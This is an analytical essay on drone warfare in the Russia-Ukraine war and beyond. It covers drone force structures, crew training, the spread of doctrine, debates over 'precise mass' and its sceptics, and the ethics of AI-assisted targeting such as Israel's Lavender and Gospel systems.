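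Russia formally established its own Unmanned Systems Forces in November 2025, nearly two years after Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) names Colonel General Denis Lyamin as the commander and lists eight brigades whose chain of command analysts have identified. Six belong to the regional groupings that run the war, and two form a reserve under the supreme commander-in-chief. Parfonov's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization* (2026) describes a branch with central control over development, procurement, training and deployment. If both accounts are right, the branch equips and trains the crews, but most of these brigades fight under the general responsible for their part of the front. This arrangement should spare Russia some of the arguments Ukraine has had.

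Nearly every figure for the size of Russia's drone force comes from Ukrainian officials. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops* (2026) reports Brovdi's estimates of 86,000 people at the start of 2026 and 114,000 by early May, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year. He warned that some of the figures might be inflated. They cover everyone assigned to work with uncrewed systems, so they are not comparable with the figure of roughly 20,000 people for Ukraine's USF.

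Russia has struggled to recruit for its drone units. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Drapatyi's predecessor, said in 2026 that only 14,500 people had signed contracts since January, about 21% of the annual target, according to Odessa Journal. IStories' *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reports that Russia has also tried to recruit university students by promising them a single year of service far from the front. If the force really grew by 28,000 in four months, many of the new members must have come from other parts of the army.

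### Concentrating specialists or spreading them out

Because good pilots and engineers are scarce, both armies had to decide whether to gather their best drone crews in a few elite units or leave them in ordinary brigades. In elite units, they can share what they learn, get the best equipment and move to wherever the fighting matters most. But a brigade commander needs a crew watching the next tree line every day, preferably one that knows the ground and will stay.

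In May 2026, Brovdi said that strike crews across Ukraine's forces averaged about three confirmed hits a month, while crews in the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) averaged 15.2. The gap seems to favour the elite USF crews, and Brovdi took it as evidence that something was wrong elsewhere. He proposed a "Standard 10" that would have every crew make at least ten hits a month, as NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* reports.

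Some of the five-to-one gap could come from moving good crews into elite units. Suppose a brigade has ten strike crews. Two of them make 12 hits a month each and the other eight make 2 each, for a total of 40. If an elite unit takes the two best crews, its crews average 12 hits and the brigade's average 2. The elite unit now looks six times as good, although the total is still 40. The move increases total hits only if better drones and support raise the two crews' results by more than the remaining crews' results fall without them.

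Crews also differ in the targets available to them. *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, 'Ace' Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* (Korshak, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Ukraine had concentrated its best drone units against Russian supply lines to Crimea. A crew above a busy road will find more targets than an equally good crew above a quiet trench. Elite crews are probably better, since they also have better equipment and support, but Brovdi's averages can't show by how much.

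Lee and Putiata say that Ukraine temporarily weakened its ordinary units by moving their best pilots into large drone formations, and that Russia is repeating the mistake. Russia's Rubikon relaxed its standards to grow quickly and still takes specialists from frontline brigades. It has also had to compete for people with another elite formation, the 50th Brigade. Rubikon's former commander left to lead that brigade, and about 600 Rubikon specialists moved there too.

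A concentrated force also gives the enemy a target whose destruction would hurt the rest of the front much more than the loss of one brigade's drone workshop. ISW says that Ukraine began an effective campaign to kill Rubikon's operators by August 2025 and had greatly reduced the centre's effectiveness by early 2026. In December 2026 Ukrainian forces struck Rubikon's bases for a second time, in occupied Berdiansk, and reported destroying a command post and a drone depot, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Rubicon Bases Struck in Berdiansk* (2026).

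Rubikon has been effective on the battlefield but not decisive. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka said that infantry had to withdraw when Rubikon's drones made resupply impossible. In autumn 2025, Russia committed several Rubikon detachments to its offensive around Pokrovsk. Russian forces took most of the city, but Ukraine prevented the deeper advance they sought.

Analysts have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from this contest. In November 2025, Tollast argued in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* that Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous units had done well when Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own, but that Ukraine now needed a centralised plan to beat Rubikon. Seven months later, Leonid Sokolov's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, argued that Russia could mobilise resources quickly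 but struggled to keep innovating, and that Ukraine was exploiting the weaknesses of a centralised force.

Both may be right. Tollast was discussing a plan, which can coordinate crews that stay in their own brigades, whereas most of Rubikon's problems come from growing too fast and putting too many valuable people in a few places.

The most useful compromise so far divides the work by distance. In summer 2025 Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army, which held 32 kilometres of front, tried a scheme that it also called Drone Line. It split the first 5 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian front positions into ten sectors and assigned crews to clear everything in them. Another 293 people, mostly from special forces, reconnaissance and artillery units, covered the next 5 kilometres and attacked supply routes with 560 drones a day. Rubikon covered everything further out. FPRI's analysts note that the specialists'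 better equipment and training let them work at greater depth. Ordinary crews can learn to watch the nearest fields, so it would make little sense to use Rubikon's engineers there.

### From sighting to confirmed hit

A drone team usually includes people who never fly an armed drone. Some crews watch, others strike, and others look for enemy drones or handle jamming. Rubikon's enlarged detachments, of 474 people each, show how specialised crews have become. The crews that steer FPV quadcopters into targets have three or four people, and reconnaissance crews have three or five. Crews of seven combine reconnaissance pilots with operators of weapons such as the Lancet, so they can attack a target they find without calling anyone else. Each detachment also has its own communications, repair and medical staff.

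In outline, a watching crew finds a target and marks its position, someone with the authority assigns a strike crew, and the watching crew stays to see the result. In Ukraine, all of them can follow the same events through Delta, which has expanded from a shared picture of the battlefield to cover targeting and planning operations, writes Noah Sylvia in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*. Users open it in a web browser. Most of it runs on large commercial data centres outside Ukraine, where Russian missiles are less of a threat, and some parts that need quick responses run closer to the front. A crew needs a reasonably good connection to use Delta, and jamming or broken equipment can cut that connection.

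Armies keep their exact rules for approving strikes secret, but the decisions have clearly moved down the ranks. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, says that a Ukrainian squad leader may now watch several square miles and direct strikes 10 to 15 kilometres away. Formal authority remains with the chain of command, but sergeants now know more and are allowed to do more. Officers used to have the best view of the battle, whereas the people watching the drone's video now often know more than the headquarters that has to approve the attack.

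Outsiders can't easily tell whether a commander's approval of a strike is a real decision. A commander who sees the same video as the crew and has time to ask questions can judge the target independently, but one who hears a short description over the radio, with the target about to drive away, depends almost entirely on the crew.

AI still plays a narrow part in this, and Sylvia found that whole processes rarely run autonomously. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory fire at drones autonomously, but operators seldom use this mode. Technicians told Sylvia that it was immature and that they lacked good enough data to train it. Such data is hard to gather because Ukraine's units are decentralised.

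Crews earn points for confirmed hits, and commanders judge units by them. In *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026), Brovdi says that USF pilots count only losses verified in Delta. He estimates that 18% to 20% of cases remain unconfirmed, so the official totals may be too low. On 3 December 2026 the USF reported a record 875 Russian soldiers hit in one day, of whom it counted 290 as killed. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record, Striking 875 Russian Personnel* (2026) also lists 769 shelters, 423 drones, 14 artillery pieces and two armoured vehicles among the day's 2,667 targets. Because this total counts a shelter the same as an artillery piece, it is a poor measure of whether the Russians can still attack.

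### Training crews and retraining them

A training centre has to train the people who support pilots as well as the pilots themselves. Ostapenko said that behind every video of a strike there is a team that prepared the pilot, planned the mission and supplied the equipment. Experienced people also need retraining when new weapons arrive. A pilot who is excellent with a radio-controlled drone still has to learn to handle one that trails a cable, and that training takes time away from the front. An army can save time by sending instructors to the crews, but it then needs instructors with recent combat experience, whom commanders are least willing to lose.

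Rubikon trains other units as well as its own. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment sees this as a large part of the danger Rubikon poses to Ukrainian drone operators, ABC17 News reports. Taking pilots from a brigade harms the brigade less if Rubikon sends back better-trained ones, but so far Rubikon has been short of people.

Russia is also preparing for the long term by setting up a military academy for its drone troops, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025). Officer cadets in its other military schools now study defence against drones. A national plan aims to train a million drone specialists by 2030 and to offer drone classes in 75% of schools, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026). Many of those pupils will never join the army, but recruiters should have far more candidates who can already fly drones.

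### From a chat message to official doctrine

Suppose a crew discovers that Russian interceptors are waiting along its usual route, and finds another approach that works. That lesson can reach official doctrine in four steps, moving more slowly and losing detail at each one.

A new technique starts as a message from one drone crew to others, perhaps with a video. It can reach hundreds of people the same evening, but anyone outside the chat group misses it. The sender may leave out the weather, the type of drone or the three failed attempts beforehand, and false lessons spread as quickly as true ones. Nobody is responsible for telling the group when the technique stops working.

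Next, a training centre has to hear about the new approach, decide whether it would work on other parts of the front and fit it into the syllabus. An instructor can add the missing explanation and let trainees practise. But a trainee who learns the approach may not reach the front for several weeks, and by then the Russians may be watching that route too.

A manual reaches more people than an instructor can, and it remains available after the instructor has gone. But the people writing it have to check the advice, agree on the wording and get senior approval. They also have to leave out details that would help the enemy if a copy were captured, and those may be the details a crew wants.

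Official doctrine comes last, because the people who write it want to be sure that a lesson applies beyond one brigade. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* finds that a NATO guide to teaching the war's lessons already covers small drones and Delta, but that the alliance has not yet fully worked them into its doctrine or officer education.

Russia's Drone Line shows that an army can write new procedures quickly when it chooses to. The Russian military keeps statistics on the performance of different types of drone and turns them into recommendations. Within a few months of the first experiment, the grouping that commands the 2nd Army had adopted the scheme, with 60 sectors in the two nearer belts. By the autumn it had cut those to 54 and reduced the number of sectors further out from 22 to 12. Other Russian armies tried their own versions. In the north-east, the 6th Army extended its middle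 belt to 25 kilometres and added another reaching 35. Some of the naval infantry fighting beside the 2nd Army never joined the scheme, which suggests that even an army that favours central orders has trouble getting all its units to follow the same procedure.

These revisions changed the distances and the number of sectors within months, but both sides kept assigning each belt of ground to a particular set of crews. Ukraine wanted a kill zone of 15 kilometres in early 2025, and by June 2026 Sokolov was describing one of up to 25 kilometres. Drivers relying on a manual that gave the earlier figure would have thought they were safe on roads where they could easily die.

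Written doctrine can probably stay current if it sticks to matters that change slowly, such as who is responsible for which ground, who may approve a strike and how a crew reports its results. Frequencies, routes and distances belong in short notices with an expiry date. But doctrine without these details gives young officers little to practise with and purchasing offices little guidance on what to buy. Officers would need the notices as well, and somebody would have to keep them up to date.

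Sources agree less on what doctrine should say about command. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* argues that headquarters may have to give up some of their role in interpreting events and choosing targets, because crews at the front know more and central control slows them down. Its proposals for training officers rest partly on its authors' experience. Sylvia, who also spoke to people in Ukraine, gives more credit to shared systems and a strong authority that makes units use them. A crew can reasonably interpret its own video, but it cannot tell from that video whether another unit is already attacking the same truck or whether anyone is watching the next road. The misunderstandings Drapatyi described were of this kind, and giving each crew more freedom would not have resolved them.

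Military academies will find it harder than frontline training centres do to keep up with changes in drone technology. Officer courses commonly take four or five years, but Ukraine's military says battlefield technology changes every few months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*). Most of the drones that cadets study in their first year at Russia's new drone academy will probably be out of use by the time those cadets graduate. The academy can still teach them to test new drones, interpret failure reports and recognise when a manual is no longer reliable.

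## The case for copying Ukraine's pace and the case against

An army that buys drones in bulk during peacetime may end up with warehouses full of outdated models, like the ones Russia's drone cadets will have studied. Some soldiers and analysts conclude that Western armies should worry less about which drone to buy and copy how quickly Ukraine replaces its drones with new models. Others think the war in Ukraine is too unusual to serve as a model, and that an army rebuilt around drones could lose the next war to an enemy with better aircraft and missiles.

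### Speed as a form of strength

"Learning velocity is a form of combat power," Buzzard writes. Weapons lose their value so quickly in Ukraine that a stockpile becomes less useful in storage, while the people who can design, build and distribute replacements remain valuable. Buzzard therefore argues that generals should care more about the system that produces the next drone than about the drone itself.

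In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, goes further than most. He concludes that the whole process of buying a weapon, from the written requirement and the tender to testing and delivery, is too slow for a war like this one. He thinks the decisive contest is moving from the front line to the factories, programmers and workshops behind it. One of his complaints about Western armies is that American contractors often keep control of the repair data and diagnostic software for the equipment they sell, so a US unit may be unable to fix its own equipment, let alone improve it.

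In *Adaptation War* (2025), written for the American think tank SCSP, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan argues that an army takes its peacetime habits into war, including its willingness or reluctance to experiment. He focuses more on officers than on drones. He wants the Pentagon to consider how much risk officers tolerate before it promotes them, and service chiefs to say openly which failures they will accept. He also wants the lessons of Ukraine adapted to the Pacific before anyone applies them there. Ryan doesn't propose copying Ukraine's drones wholesale, which is the idea sceptics often attack.

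If both armies adapt every few weeks, neither may gain much from its speed, though a slow army facing a quick one would still be in trouble. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, compares the contest to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice must run as hard as she can to stay in the same place.

The value of fast updates also depends on how long the war lasts. In a five-year war, a military that updates its software every six weeks can do so 43 times. In a two-month war it can do so only once, and the side that starts with more good missiles probably wins. Supporters of speed can answer that governments are bad at predicting how long wars will last, and that many people expected the war in Ukraine to be over in days.

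The most serious difficulty with copying Ukraine's pace is that a peacetime army gets no feedback from a real opponent. It could revise its drones every six weeks without knowing whether they were getting better. To make the faster pace useful, it would have to test equipment in Ukraine, use Ukrainian data, or hold exercises that the opposing side has a real chance of winning.

### Precise mass

People who argue for speed usually also argue for fielding weapons in larger numbers. Michael Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for this approach, which *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) defines as the large-scale use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. From the 1990s, Western armed forces managed with fewer weapons because each one was more accurate. Commercial parts and cheap computing now let Ukraine, Russia and Iran field accurate weapons in large numbers.

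A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. A Patriot missile, which can shoot it down, costs about $4 million. By 2 March 2026, shortly after the war with Iran began, the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 Iranian drones. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025, so firing one at each drone would have used more than a year's output. The price comparison overstates the problem, because a $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a far more expensive radar. But a country can still run out of missiles, which Horowitz and Kahn also worry about.

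Believers in precise mass can cite the same war against the view that drones matter only in a stalemate. The United States and Israel had much stronger air forces than Iran, and no trench line separated the two sides. Even so, one Iranian drone attack killed six American service members, and the steady barrages helped destroy US radars. Zagorodnyuk argues that the air now has layers, so jets can control the altitudes at which they fight while drones keep operating below them. However, defenders shot down most of Iran's drones, and these were long-range weapons, many of them aimed at bases and other fixed sites. Their use therefore doesn't show whether small FPVs would stop an armoured brigade.

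Davis uses the work of Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer who studied missile salvos, to explain why numbers matter so much. In a simple version of Hughes's model, a force's losses equal the number of accurate shots fired at it minus the number it can stop, all divided by the number of hits needed to destroy one vehicle. If ten vehicles can each stop two drones and survive one hit but not two, an attack by 20 accurate drones destroys none of them. With 30 drones, ten get through and destroy five vehicles, and with 40, all ten vehicles are destroyed.

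Cheap drones make that threshold easy to pass, so Davis wants troops to stay spread out until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, gather briefly to take an objective, and then scatter again. But the model also supports the sceptics' case. If each of those ten vehicles could stop three drones instead of two, the attack by 30 would fail completely. A modest improvement in defence can therefore defeat a very large number of drones, at least until the enemy builds more.

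### How often the drones hit

Between 60% and 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024, according to research by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI. Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, cites this research in *What Military Revolution?* as evidence against a revolution, and blames the failures on jamming, bad weather, difficult ground and operator error. He adds that the drones that did arrive were unable to destroy the armoured vehicles they targeted. That can't be true of all of them, since Davis cites reports that FPVs caused half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks.

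The 2024 RUSI figure mostly predates the mass production of cable-controlled drones and the wider spread of terminal guidance, either of which could have raised the hit rate. Two more years of Russian countermeasures could have lowered it. A comparable hit rate for 2026 does not seem to be public, and other later figures measure different things. In August 2025 the airpower specialist Justin Bronk wrote in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* that usually only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reached their targets, but he gave no percentage and included long-range drones. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (2026), attribute 75% to 85% of casualties in the frontline kill zone to drones, but that share depends on how many drones the armies launch as well as how often they hit.

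Frequent misses may not matter much when a weapon is this cheap. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 FPVs, and that this would give the army 13 successes even at an assumed success rate of one in ten. At the rates RUSI found in 2024, between 26 and 52 of those 130 drones would reach a target, though reaching a tank is easier than destroying it.

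Launching more drones can make up for a low success rate, but it takes time. At a 40% success rate, a crew needs five drones for a 90% chance that at least one arrives. At 20%, it needs 11. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a jammer that stopped the first drone will probably stop the second. A crew watching a trench all week has time for repeated attempts. If a column of tanks is approaching, it might not have time for 11, which is why, according to Bronk, many Ukrainian commanders still prize anti-tank missiles and artillery for stopping a breakthrough.

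### A war that suits drones

In *America's Drone Delusion*, Bronk (2025) argues that drones dominate in Ukraine because of how the war went. Both armies lost many of their best armoured units early on, neither won control of the air, and artillery ammunition and launchers became scarce. Since mid-2023 neither side has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre, in which infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft support one another while moving. Instead, small groups of infantry pick their way through minefields towards fixed defences, and cheap quadcopters are very good at killing soldiers who advance this way. Even in these conditions, Bronk thinks Russia's heavy glide bombs did more than drones to drive Ukrainians out of fortified positions in 2024 and 2025.

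Drones would lose much of their price advantage in a Pacific war, where they would have to cross an ocean. Bronk gives a range of about 15 miles for the longest-range cable-controlled FPV drones in common use. American fighters can fly 350 to 600 miles to a fight and still return, and even they would need refuelling to reach Taiwan from a usable base. A drone that could make the journey and be useful on arrival would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an uncrewed jet built to accompany fighters could cost $20 million to $30 million.

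China has the world's largest drone industry but is putting its main military effort into crewed aircraft, warships and advanced missiles. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Bronk expects China to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030, and counts roughly 60 modern Chinese radar aircraft against 16 American ones that are serviceable but badly worn. He would spend on closing those gaps first. He makes an exception for Taiwan, which could use hundreds of thousands of small drones, or even millions, against troops landing on its beaches.

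His advice to European armies rests instead on Russia's years of experience in stopping Ukrainian drones, which have probably given it the best defences against them in the world. If NATO armies relied on drones, they would be attacking Russia where it is best prepared. A guided bomb costs $20,000 to $30,000, about as much as a cheap Shahed, and can destroy an armoured vehicle or a command post if a jet can get close enough to drop it.

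That proviso matters because Bronk admits that European air forces need urgent investment before they could break down Russia's air defences. If they tried and failed, NATO's armies would be in much the same position as Ukraine's, but without its drones or its experience of using them. Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked aircraft and infantry, but objects to calling them a "poor man's airpower". Richer armies may also need what Ukraine developed out of necessity.

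Bronk also argued in 2025 that Ukraine was among the world's best at using drones but was still slowly losing ground. This was a fair point, but events since have weakened it. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, and give drones much of the credit. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian advances have largely stalled this year. In April Russia occupied 141 square kilometres, and Ukraine's defence minister put its losses that month at 35,203 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, about 250 for each square kilometre. Drones may not be the only reason, because Ukraine had also learned to deal with small parties of infiltrating infantry, and in February it restricted Russia's use of Starlink satellite links on long-range drones. Ukraine's gains are also much smaller than the breakthroughs that Bronk thinks require aircraft and armour.

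### Bad infantry and good cavalry

The historian Jeremy Black wrote that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". Salinas and LeVay (2026) apply this to Ukraine in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* They argue that knights dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman state that had trained and paid disciplined infantry was gone. When the Swiss produced good infantry again, cavalry lost its advantage, although nobody had invented a new weapon.

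Salinas and LeVay treat Russia's army as an example of bad infantry. In 2022 it advanced on Kyiv faster than its supplies could follow. Its tanks lacked infantry protection, and its aircraft gave little support. After that failed, it dug in, and drones worked well against troops who stayed put. They argue that an army that moved quickly with air support would overrun the drone crews or force them to keep relocating, reducing drones to a deadly nuisance. They point out that nobody has yet seen large forces with drones meet before either had time to dig in.

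The timing partly supports them. Russia's advance on Kyiv failed before FPVs arrived in large numbers, so those drones can't have caused the failure. But the armies may now be stuck for a different reason. If drones hit any group of vehicles that gathers for an attack, as Zagorodnyuk says, then they partly cause the poor manoeuvre. A better-trained army would face the same problem, although it might cope better.

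Salinas and LeVay had themselves argued in 2025 that drones were a military revolution. They say that what changed their minds was mainly a better understanding of why drones had become so prominent in the war, rather than the war itself. Salinas gained that understanding by reading 2,500 years of military history for his doctoral exams. They also concede that they may have judged Russia too harshly by Western standards, and that heavy attrition may be normal in modern war. The essay is unusually candid, but its main prediction rests on analogy.

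Analogies with old weapons can also support opposite conclusions. Eric Wesley, a retired US general who advises a counter-drone company, argues in a Modern War Institute article that the drone resembles the machine gun of the First World War, a problem that armies eventually solved with the tank. Horowitz and Kahn cite the machine gun as a weapon that became a regular part of war. Both are right, since armies learned to attack again but still needed machine guns.

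### When innovation makes an army worse

Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, gives sceptics a more general theory. Kuo argues that when an army's commitments grow while its resources shrink, its leaders are tempted by a new weapon that they hope will let them meet every commitment with fewer resources. They fund it by cutting older forces before they have good evidence that it works. In war, the new weapon can't do the whole job, the enemy exploits the gap left by the cuts, and soldiers have to relearn the old methods while fighting.

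Britain's army did something like this with tanks between the world wars. It was bold and inventive, with an experimental mechanised force and a doctrine built around movement. Tuck (2023), summarising Kuo, explains that it relied too heavily on tanks and too little on infantry and artillery working with them, and suffered for it in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, compares the British with the Germans, who had also embraced armoured warfare but did much better. Greenwood lists two American examples from Kuo. The US Air Force concentrated on long-range nuclear bombing and neglected skills it needed in Korea, and the US Army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield that never came.

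The German comparison shows that Kuo is warning about what an army gives up and how soon, not opposing innovation itself. His warning applies mainly to peacetime, when an army may not discover that a change was a mistake until its next war. A few historical cases can show that harmful innovation happens, but not how common it is. Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) looked for clear cases in the American military and found only failures to innovate.

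Kuo's theory would be most worrying if armies were already scrapping jets and artillery to pay for drones. But Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, as of March 2026, the United States was spending less than 0.5% of its defence budget on fielding precise mass, which is too little to require deep cuts to the air force. The danger would grow if that share rose quickly and the total budget did not.

### What armies learned from tanks in Spain

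The Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939 was the first major test of tanks since the First World War, and observers disagreed about its lessons, much as observers now disagree about Ukraine's. Some thought it offered valuable evidence for the debate over how armies should use tanks. Others, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, doubted that a major army could learn much from it, because there were few tanks, the tactics were poor and conditions in Spain were peculiar.

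Tanks became central to the next war, so anyone who concluded from their poor showing in Spain that they had little future made a serious mistake, though the doubters had good reasons. The Red Army, which had supplied tanks and crews, learned useful things about the machines but ignored or misunderstood many of the tactical lessons. Partly because of Spain, it broke up its large tank corps in 1939, then began creating new ones in 1940 after German armoured divisions helped defeat France.

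The Spanish Civil War therefore complicates the arguments of both camps. The Red Army erred by drawing a firm lesson from a small and unusual war, as today's sceptics would expect. But it concluded that massed tanks didn't work, and an army that now dismissed drones because of their performance in one stalemate could repeat the error. Rehman (2026), in *A Little World War*, compares Spain with Ukraine at length, and a summary from his publisher, HCSS, says that Western powers often misread Spain and sometimes used it to reinforce bad doctrine. Modern War Institute's *The Future of Drones in the US Army* recounts how France had already made a similar mistake with its own victories, when its war college studied the successful French campaigns of 1918 too narrowly.

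More evidence doesn't necessarily change the minds of people who have already made them up. *An Alternative History of AirLand Battle, Part II* (Johnson and Alessi-Friedlander, 2022) describes how the branches of the US Army studied Germany's early victories in the Second World War. The infantry chief credited German infantry, the airmen credited bombing, and in February 1942 the chief of cavalry urged an immediate increase in horses. Johnson and Alessi-Friedlander think they were all sincere. Drone makers and fighter pilots are probably also sincere about the lessons they draw from Ukraine.

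### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two camps agree on more than their articles' titles suggest. Zagorodnyuk doesn't think drones make other weapons redundant, and Buzzard says artillery and mines still matter, particularly when bad weather limits drones. Bronk wants every NATO army to have good defences against drones. They disagree mainly about how to spend additional money, and about how much of the drones' success in Ukraine would be repeated elsewhere.

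The best test of these two views would be a battle between experienced drone crews and a capable army on the move. Salinas and LeVay expect the drones to do limited damage, while Zagorodnyuk expects them to find and hit the attackers before they can gather. Analysts would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a capable army, because otherwise a sceptic could dismiss any army defeated by drones as a bad one.

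An exercise could stand in for that battle if it had realistic jamming and as many drones as a real front. The organisers should run it twice, once after the drone crews have had weeks to prepare their positions and once with both sides moving from the start. If the drones stopped the attack only in the first version, the static front would explain much of their success in Ukraine.

Hit rates would help too, but analysts need separate figures for quiet days and large assaults, because the difference between them matters most and an overall average would hide it. The figures need to compare the same type of drone and include how long each successful attack took. If hit rates held up during assaults, that would weaken Bronk's case for relying on missiles and artillery at those moments.

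An army could test the value of speed in peacetime by letting some units change their drones and software every few weeks while others kept a fixed design for a year, then sending both against a jammer that neither had faced. If the units that kept changing did no better, their changes would have taught them little. Testing Kuo's warning would require a longer record of what each army cut to pay for its drones and whether it later had to buy those things back.

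## The case for restraint and the case that fast fielding can be safe

Advocates of restraint ask who gets hurt when a fast-changing weapon fails, while enthusiasts and sceptics mostly judge it by whether it helps an army win. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for new international law to keep the use of force under human control, and Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the campaign, investigates civilian deaths. Many defence officials answer that armies have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, and that combat is the quickest way to find out which ones are.

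### The argument for restraint

Civilians under a bombing campaign have no say in whether an army tries out new software on them. After an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that the suffering in war falls on "civilians with no power in the decisions that led to conflict" (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*).

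Lack of consent isn't by itself a reason to reject new weapons, because civilians don't consent to old ones either, and a new guided bomb may endanger them less than an old unguided one. The objection is stronger when an army accepts a higher chance of error now because it expects to fix the faults later, since the civilians under attack then bear extra risk for improvements that benefit other people.

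In a similar situation in medicine, American researchers may try an unproven treatment on an unconscious patient without consent if the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unsatisfactory and the patient stands to benefit. A Ukrainian village comes fairly close to meeting that standard when its own army tries a new interceptor overhead, because a Russian drone might otherwise hit a home there. A family in Gaza or Minab is far from meeting it, because it gains nothing from improvements to its enemy's software.

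Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, worries more that a practice can become normal before any parliament has debated it. Bode argues that rules about force grow out of what armies repeatedly do as well as out of treaties. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied air defence systems, which have had automatic modes for decades. As these systems became faster and more complicated, the operators' role shrank to approving decisions they often lacked the time and information to question, though governments continued to call this human control.

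Use in combat also helps sell weapons. Loewenstein (2023) argues in *The Palestine Laboratory* that Israeli companies have long advertised products used against Palestinians as "battle-tested". Hunder (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that Ukraine attracts foreign AI companies with combat data and the chance to test their systems. "This is the place where you can understand whether your system works," says Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre.

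The Pentagon has also helped advertise these products. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks after the Minab strike, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. The next day, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke at a conference held by Palantir, which makes the military's main targeting software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Stanley explained what the software did and called it "revolutionary".

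A buyer is right to prefer a weapon with a combat record to one backed only by the manufacturer's claims, but "battle-tested" means only that somebody has used the weapon in a war. The Switchblade had already been used in battle when Ukrainian units complained that it wasn't up to the job. A buyer would also need to know how often a weapon hit its target, what else it hit and in what conditions.

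### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel ran short of targets at the start of its war in Gaza. About 48 hours in, Herzi Halevi, who then led the army, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By the army's count, it hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than double the total for the 51-day war of 2014 and roughly three times the daily rate.

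Two programs helped supply the targets. The Gospel classifies buildings by their use and suggests which ones to strike. Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong, or be close, to an armed group such as the military wing of Hamas, according to Woodcock and Rehak (2026) in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on the system in June 2026.

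Lavender uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. The army starts with a few people it has confirmed as militants and treats everybody else as unknown. The program then scores people by how closely their phone locations, payments, movements and family ties resemble those of the confirmed militants. Officers pick a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. The weakness is that the program has no confirmed civilians to compare with the militants, and a policeman or a militant's cousin may phone the same people and visit the same places as a fighter.

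Most of what the public knows about Lavender's use in the first months of the war comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army authorised wide use of the list after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said that in the early weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often bombed these men at home.

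If that 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. If the rate came from a sample of 300, the true number could be between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Being on the list didn't always lead to an attack, and the army hasn't published how many of the people on it were bombed.

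The sample was a real test, but the army relied on it for more than it could show. It measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil service, at a single threshold. Abraham's sources said the threshold changed, and a looser one included police and civil defence workers.

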